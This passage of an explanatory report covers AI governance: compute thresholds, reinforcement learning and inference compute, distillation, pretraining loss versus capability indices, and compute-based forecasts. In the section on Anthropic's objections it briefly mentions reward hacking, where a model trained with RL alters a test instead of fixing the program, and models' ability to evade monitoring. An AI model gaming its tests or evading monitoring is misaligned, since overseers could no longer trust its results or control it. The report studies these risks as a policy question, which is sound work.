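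These figures leave out failed experiments, work contributed by earlier papers, most later large-scale tests, and innovations that companies kept secret. But researchers may have used more compute than they needed, since they would probably use it more carefully if they had less. Among innovations that needed real training runs, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably.

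Scale-dependent gains give the defenders a better argument. A method that would be excellent at 10^25 FLOP may look ordinary, or even worse than the old one, in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could stop researchers from recognising such methods. Forethought adds that larger experiments make them easier to spot, so it would be hard to hold back algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow. But the transformer, the most important example in their data, doesn't fit this argument very well, because Sanderson and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP, which is hard to overlook in a small experiment.

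Someone who wants to build a dangerous model just under a cap also only needs methods that work at that scale, not at 10^26 FLOP, and can test them without breaking the cap. The reply is weaker still for thresholds that only require reporting or safety tests, because the largest companies can still run experiments of any size. Their discoveries can reach developers below the threshold through published papers, leaks and employees who change jobs.

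## Capability gained through reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

A training compute total counts every FLOP equally, but a FLOP of RL can improve a model far more or far less than a FLOP of pretraining, depending on the task and on how good the model already is. The total can also leave out two sources of capability, the compute a model uses while answering and the compute used to train a larger model that it learned from.

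### What a small amount of RL can do

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. GPT-4o answers straight away. OpenAI trained o1 with RL to reason at length before answering, and o1-high is the version that reasons longest.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
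|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% |

Their best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. They argue that using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. The Chinchilla formula supports this, because training on 10% more text shrinks only the formula's last term, by about 3.5% with the exponent of 0.37 from controlled experiments.

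Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, o1's total was below 4.2 × 10^25, and anyone who saw only the two totals would expect nearly identical models.

OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so the 10% is a guess. RL taught o1 to make good use of long reasoning, but that reasoning also takes inference compute on every question, so RL doesn't explain the whole gain. A second example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, compares one model at different points in its training. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when RL began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that the RL compute was a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute.

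RL doesn't always improve performance this much. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. That was roughly 10^26 FLOP of RL, but Ord finds that performance doesn't seem to have improved much, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord attributes RL's inefficiency to how little information it gives a model. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but an RL task that ends in success or failure provides at most one bit, however long the attempt. If an attempt takes a million tokens, the model learns on the order of a millionth as much per FLOP as in pretraining.

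This is compatible with o1's results, because bits of feedback and test scores measure different things. A pretrained model already has much of the knowledge it needs, so a few bits about which habits lead to correct answers can help it a lot. But Ord's argument suggests that RL will require more compute as developers train models on longer tasks.

Two RL runs that use the same total compute can also allocate it differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) divides the compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the answers. Scoring takes almost no compute if a simple program checks the answers, but it can take a substantial share if a second model judges them.

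### GPT-5 and the share of compute that goes to RL

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. Instead, it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

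Epoch AI's explanation is that better RL let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, and the new methods would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but this would have needed more experiments, training data and time, and its competitors were catching up or already ahead in coding.

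The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute also differ. Epoch AI's calculation from chips and running time gives 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, but its estimate from benchmark scores is 6.4 × 10^25. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model. If so, and if GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5's total was below the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 unless its later training took more than 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

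The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

RL's share of training compute has risen quickly, though few developers disclose it. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending only a small amount on RL, according to Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*. DeepSeek's R1 used 147,000 chip-hours for RL, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The clearest later figures come from Cursor, a coding-tool maker. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up RL 20-fold on an existing base model, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. Two versions later, 85% of the compute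 went into additional training and RL, according to Cursor's *Composer*.

| Model | Later training as a percentage of pretraining compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most models before September 2024 | About 1% | Epoch AI |
| o1 | Under 10% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5%, in chip-hours | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 20% | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Ord |
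| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Cursor |

The gap between the two DeepSeek figures is larger than it appears. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour during RL than during pretraining, because text generation is limited by memory access. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 5 to 20% for RL and 15 to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1's 5% of chip-hours is less than 3% of FLOP, compared with 20% for a closely related model.

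Cursor's figures are weak evidence about the leading AI companies because Cursor specialises in coding and builds on open-weight models that other companies pretrained. The 85% figure may also include further pretraining, which Cursor used for the previous version.

RL compute grew about tenfold every three to five months in the first year or so of reasoning models. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would match pretraining compute after eight months. From then on, a company could sustain that growth only by rapidly increasing its whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected the fall in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

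As RL's share of training compute grows, the total starts to reflect it again. Cursor attributes 15% of Composer 2.5's compute to its base model, including the pretraining of Kimi K2, which took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If Cursor's percentages are shares of FLOP, the finished model took at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The arithmetic of inference

A model does only the forward pass when it answers, so inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters does 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If it uses a million tokens on a task, it does 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which takes one H100 less than four minutes at peak speed. A billion such tasks take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice as much as a 10^26 FLOP training run.

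Pretraining takes 6N FLOP per token, three times as much as inference. A model of any size therefore uses more compute for inference than for pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that would take 60 million tasks of a million tokens each.

The 2N rule leaves out attention, which can account for most of the computation when a model reasons at great length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, so by the 2N rule it should need more FLOP per token. But with a million tokens of text, it needs only 27% as many, because DeepSeek redesigned the attention step.

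Developers and users can use extra inference compute most simply by letting the model write out more intermediate steps, which gives it a chance to notice mistakes and try another approach. They can also run the model repeatedly. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. The attempts usually aren't independent, though, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to tell which answer is right, such as running tests on code the model wrote.

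A user who can't check answers can run a model several times and take the most common answer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested doing this with ten runs of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which would cost ten times as much as one run and score higher on many benchmarks.

A team of agents can divide a job into parts, work on them at the same time and check one another's results. If a hundred agents each processed a million tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model, they would use 2 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Tools can also raise performance, and running a search or a program may take very little model arithmetic.

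Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing pretraining compute 3- to 10-fold. Four tenfold increases in inference compute would therefore match an 81- to 10,000-fold increase in pretraining compute, if the gains continue. The gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude, although developers have been raising that limit. The estimate comes from a 2023 Epoch AI analysis, published before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it is a rough guide to current reasoning models.

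DeepSeek's V4 models are a more recent example. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter as much. With a larger reasoning budget, Flash gets results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tests, but it still does worse on factual knowledge and the most difficult agent tasks.

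### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. Ordinary pretraining shows a model which token came next in a text. A teacher also gives the student a probability for every token that could have come next, so the student gets more information from the same text.

Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, then processes another 10 trillion to produce the probabilities used to train a student with 20 billion active parameters.

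| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Running the teacher for the student | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The student's training accounts for less than 2% of the arithmetic operations. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That 3% does not measure the compute needed to build DistilBERT without a teacher.

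Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation saves compute. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary pretraining if a teacher already existed or would have other uses, and if the student's training budget wasn't too large for its size. If a developer had to train a teacher for just one student, pretraining the student directly was better. A stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student couldn't learn to imitate it.

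Much of the apparent reduction in compute is therefore compute that someone has already used on another model. Meta distilled two smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding all of Behemoth's compute to each student's total would count the same compute twice, while leaving it out would understate the compute behind both.

The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single V4 model to learn from all of them. The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro excludes all of this later training.

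Developers can also use inference to create a better teacher. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, which made it play better than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, then used the improved network to guide the next search. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone, which didn't use the extra inference compute, had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models but stresses that it could stall early or take years of engineering.

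### What this means for compute thresholds

If extra inference can substitute for training compute, a model trained below a legal threshold can perform as well as one trained above it. Ord regards this as a serious complication for rules based on training compute. The o1 and V4-Flash results support the substitution claim for mathematics and science, where a developer can check answers during training. They are weaker evidence for tasks that depend on obscure knowledge or are hard to check.

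Heavy inference also limits how widely a capability can spread at first. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, a company with a fixed number of chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Governments might then see a capability demonstrated before most people could afford it. But someone misusing a model for a few important tasks could pay for a lot of inference on each one.

If companies instead use inference mainly to train better models, their internal systems could improve substantially while the public and policymakers see only older ones. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose the current capabilities of their systems and their plans for improving them.

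Regulators could also test models with large inference budgets, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account. But Brown says that measuring what a model can do with $1 million of inference might cost billions of dollars for each release, because an accurate benchmark needs many attempts at hundreds of problems. A test with a smaller budget may underestimate what a well-funded user could achieve.

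*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms governments could use to regulate inference directly, by monitoring how people run models, verifying what operators report and enforcing limits. Ansari rates 15 of them as relying on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. That rating doesn't mean the technology is good enough for regulation, and Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, and the ratings don't cover models that people run on their own computers.

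The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person independently rated seven mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. Inference is also harder to control in practice than training, because it consists of huge numbers of small requests, whereas a large training run usually has one identifiable customer. Inspecting those requests raises privacy problems. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on inference.

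### Why the base model still matters

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that RL and inference work well only on a strong base model, which still takes a lot of compute to pretrain. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with RL on puzzles with known solutions.

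Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, a model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The best split of a small compute budget was mostly pretraining, but RL's optimal share grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

RL mainly made the models more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try. For the larger models, it barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, and further pretraining often raised that chance more than RL did. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes made correct moves more likely that the model had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

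The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text. These experiments are very small. The largest pretraining budget for chess was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/150,000 of the EU's threshold. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL, which provides some support from a commercial model.

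However, a company can start from a strong base model that another company built. Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%. That is level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (69.4%) but well below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (82.7%). Since both versions used the same base, the improvement came from Cursor's later work.

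The reply is therefore strongest for the most capable models. Ord accepts it for those models, because models with large training budgets can use extra inference too. Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute.

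## Pretraining loss and capability indices as replacements for compute

A regulator or company can set limits on a trained model's performance instead of on the FLOP, parameters or power that went into it. In late 2026 senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic debated two ways to measure that performance: pretraining loss and a capability index built from many benchmarks.

### Loss and perplexity

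Suppose that a test text has T tokens, and that the model, having seen the earlier tokens, gives the correct token at position t a probability of p_t. Then:

loss = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity and loss can each be calculated from the other, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss. OpenAI reports the loss as "log-perplexity". It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and newer models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 and the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

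OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, though the gain may look small. One likely reason is that most tokens in a text are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. Once a model has learned those, further improvement has to come from the few tokens that depend on understanding the text.

Pretraining loss is a closer proxy for capability than FLOP because it already reflects better pretraining methods. A new method that reaches the same loss with a quarter of the arithmetic lowers the FLOP total but not the loss. Legislators therefore wouldn't have to lower a loss limit every year to keep up with such methods, as they would a compute threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer would have to use a third as much pretraining compute as the year before to stay at the loss limit.

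A METR employee, speaking personally, made a similar argument in a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The employee doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for a limit, but thought it was much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

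### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data.

Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan summarises the plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

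Loss limits are hard to set. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain fitted, a company at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months. At the 2022–2025 rate, it would take nearly three years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A company could therefore agree to stop at 0.70 without knowing what a model at 0.71 could do.

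Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the company's most important publication in a while and said common limits would help ensure safety and control. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining was still improving.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models still improved a great deal in those years, mostly through post-training and longer reasoning.

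### Anthropic's three objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first was that loss doesn't measure the gains from RL. The table combines the loss and index figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, with public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic calculates its own version of the index.

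| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 | 130.0 (no interval) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
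| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss is a better guide when comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, since neither had the RL that taught o1 and o3 to reason at length. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. This is only one pair, but it fits the idea that loss tracks capability when later training is similar.

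Loss also misses gains from inference. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's perplexity doesn't fall when it reasons step by step before answering.

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could game the measure by changing how they organise training or format the evaluation. For example, a developer could save most of its code data for a stage after pretraining. The base model would then predict code badly and stay within the limit, but the finished model would still learn the code. In a more extreme case, the model that never uses the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one.

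The third objection was that a limit on loss would push companies towards RL, which could be more dangerous. RL rewards results, so a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. Lorica notes that Anthropic also raised the concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Capability might then jump when they moved past the limit.

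These objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, which could cover RL if companies chose them well. Kaplan wants to track several measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers' work. Kaplan acknowledges that there is no solid science of alignment yet.

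### Why the companies' losses can't be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. Code that repeats standard phrases or follows a strict style is easier to predict, so one company's model could have a lower loss just because its test was easier.

The companies also split text into tokens differently, which distorts comparisons of loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this. Two models with a total loss of 24 on an 80-character sentence would both have a loss of 0.3 per character, even if they split the sentence into different numbers of tokens.

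Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the two curves, according to oaoage. But the tokenizer affects slopes too. If the total loss on the sentence fell from 24 to 21.6, the loss per token would fall by 0.2 for a model that splits it into 12 tokens and by 0.15 for one that splits it into 16. Comparing percentage drops would avoid that problem, since both losses would fall by 10%, but it wouldn't correct for differences in the test text.

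According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR compared the slopes and thinks Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

OpenAI's series may be unreliable even on its own. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected its published figures for that. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data. Ord also notes that OpenAI tests on code and that recent models are trained more on code, which could exaggerate their general improvement.

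In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters by measuring the perplexity of open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov corrected for the models' tokenizers. Perplexities on the three sets of text were strongly correlated, and the main results didn't depend on which set Ivanov used. This makes Ord's concern about code look less serious, although Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models or its private code.

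### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI builds the ECI with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method is called item response theory, and exam boards use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. Besides each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, it estimates how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones:

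expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the sharpness. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 140, but one has a sharpness of 0.1 and the other 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 would be expected to score 27% on the first and 12% on the second. A model with a capability of 150 would be expected to score 73% and 88%. The same 20-point difference in capability therefore raises the score by 46 percentage points on one benchmark and 76 on the other. On a third benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and a sharpness of 0.2, the two models would be expected to score 98% and almost 100%, so that benchmark would barely distinguish them.

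A point on the index has no natural meaning. The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) have no uncertainty intervals, which suggests that Epoch AI fixed them to set the scale. If so, one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as someone with an IQ of 115 isn't 15% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. A rise from 130 to 140 may also differ in practice from a rise from 150 to 160, even though both are 10 points.

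The 2026 version of the index uses a Bayesian method to calculate how probable different capability scores are given the benchmark results. If the method's assumptions are right, a model's true score has a 90% chance of being within the published interval. The intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap, so o3 is very probably more capable on this scale. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0–164.9) and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3–165.8). These scores are too close to rank the two models.

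Some intervals are lopsided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scores 143.8 with an interval of 140.5 to 157.8. None of the intervals accounts for the possibility that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, or that developers have tuned their models to do well on them.

Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the notes *Epoch AI*. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. The two sets of results overlap too little for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with the public ones. Still, for the seven models in the table, the two versions' scores differ by at most two points and give the same ranking.

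### How much progress a loss limit would miss

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Ivanov tried to estimate how much of this kind of progress could continue if pretraining loss stopped falling.

The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation of this form:

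ECI = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c, which is how much newer models gain per year when perplexity stays the same, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so 52% of the progress would have remained at a fixed perplexity (interval 35% to 75%).

If these results also hold for the leading closed models, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years at the limit would still raise scores by about 14 points, roughly a year's normal progress for open-weight models. Ivanov isn't sure that the results transfer. The rate under a real limit could be higher, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably spend more on RL. It could also be lower, because open-weight developers may have made some of their gains by training on the outputs of stronger closed models,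 and a limit would slow the improvement of those models.

Loss and index scores also diverged in 2026, this time in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss started falling about four to ten times faster, depending on how METR fitted the trend, but METR found no matching change in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Public ECI scores are reasonably consistent with this finding. The highest score rose by about 12 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, and by another 7 over the next six months.

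Techkoll reports that three METR researchers have suggested an explanation. Models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Models can use many tokens on both indices, so improvement in either skill can raise a score. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from better prediction afterwards, which would keep the overall pace of improvement fairly steady. This is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

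### Time horizons

METR also measures capability in a unit that is easier to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a four-hour horizon hasn't necessarily worked for four hours, and it can't be relied on to finish a four-hour task.

When Epoch AI compares time horizons with the ECI, it uses the logarithm of the horizon. The ECI has risen by a fairly constant number of points a year, while horizons have tended to grow by a fairly constant factor. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is the same size, whether from one hour to two or from eight hours to 16. If horizons doubled every four months while the ECI rose by 14 points a year, each doubling would correspond to about 4.7 points. That conversion would hold only while both trends continued and for the kinds of task that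 METR tests.

The horizons themselves are less certain than their growth. METR usually sets a task's length by averaging the times of the people who succeeded at it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a measured eight-hour horizon could be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

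A legal limit set at an eight-hour horizon would therefore be much less reliable than a statement that horizons had doubled. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out an error in the doubling time, because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

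### Turning points into danger

A single capability score can lead people to convert points directly into harm. For example, a LessWrong post from November 2026 treats every five ECI points as a doubling of danger. Its author calls this inaccurate, so repeating the conversion without that warning would be a mistake.

At 14 index points a year, the rule implies that each year's most capable model is about seven times as dangerous as the previous year's. If danger means the probability of a catastrophe and starts at 1%, it passes 100% in less than two and a half years, which is impossible. If danger means expected deaths or economic damage, supporting the rule requires evidence about how those rise with the index, which benchmark scores don't provide.

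The conversion also magnifies small uncertainties in the index scores. o3 is 12 points above GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index and 9.4 points above it on the public index, which would make it 5.3 or 3.7 times as dangerous, respectively. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval is 6.4 points wide, so its danger would be uncertain by a factor of 2.4 even if the rule were exactly right.

Models with equal scores can also pose very different risks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini both score about 149, but only DeepSeek's model has open weights, which makes its misuse harder to stop. A developer could greatly improve a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses without changing its score much if few of the benchmarks test that knowledge.

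## Forecasts, delays and caps: turning compute into time

Forecasters use trends in compute to predict when AI will reach a certain capability, and governments could limit compute to postpone that date. Both uses turn FLOP into years, which requires an assumption about how fast everything else improves.

### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* counts progress in orders of magnitude, which lets Aschenbrenner add growth rates instead of multiplying them. Aschenbrenner expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. A third source of progress, "unhobbling", covers changes that make a trained model more useful, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools.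 Aschenbrenner thought unhobbling mattered about as much but couldn't put it on the same scale.

Aschenbrenner then inferred capability from the total. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he compared the first model to a preschooler and the second to a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and a similar jump in ability. He therefore called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

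| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude more training compute a year, which implies 6 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP by now | The largest known run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| A training cluster of about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | The Colossus 2 site has at least 1.1 million |
| Algorithmic efficiency up 3.2-fold a year | Estimates run from 1.6-fold to 60-fold |
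| Models that reason at length and operate computers | Developers have built both |
| Models that can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Not fully, but some forecasters expect it in 2027 |

The first range is wide because the essay put GPT-4's training compute between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, though companies may have done larger ones in secret. The cluster forecast was about right. The largest site had 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 passed a million later in the year, although a site's chips aren't all used for one model.

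The capability forecast has held up well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and calculate that AI's contribution speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

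But the mix of ingredients differs from the one Aschenbrenner described. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, at most 13 times the essay's lowest figure for GPT-4 and 2.5 times its highest. The essay expected about 75 times GPT-4's compute by now. A forecast can be right about the total but wrong about its parts, which matters if a government plans to limit only one of them.

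### Do the growth rates multiply?

Adding orders of magnitude treats each source of progress as independent, but they interact. Some of the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, so they would have been smaller if compute had grown more slowly. Unhobbling also takes compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up RL at the current rate for only one or two more years before they ran short of chips.

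About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from longer training runs, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. A company that starts a very long run commits itself to today's chips and methods, while a competitor who waits can start with better ones. If compute has grown fivefold a year and a third of that growth (on a log scale) came from longer runs, growth without them would be about 2.9-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

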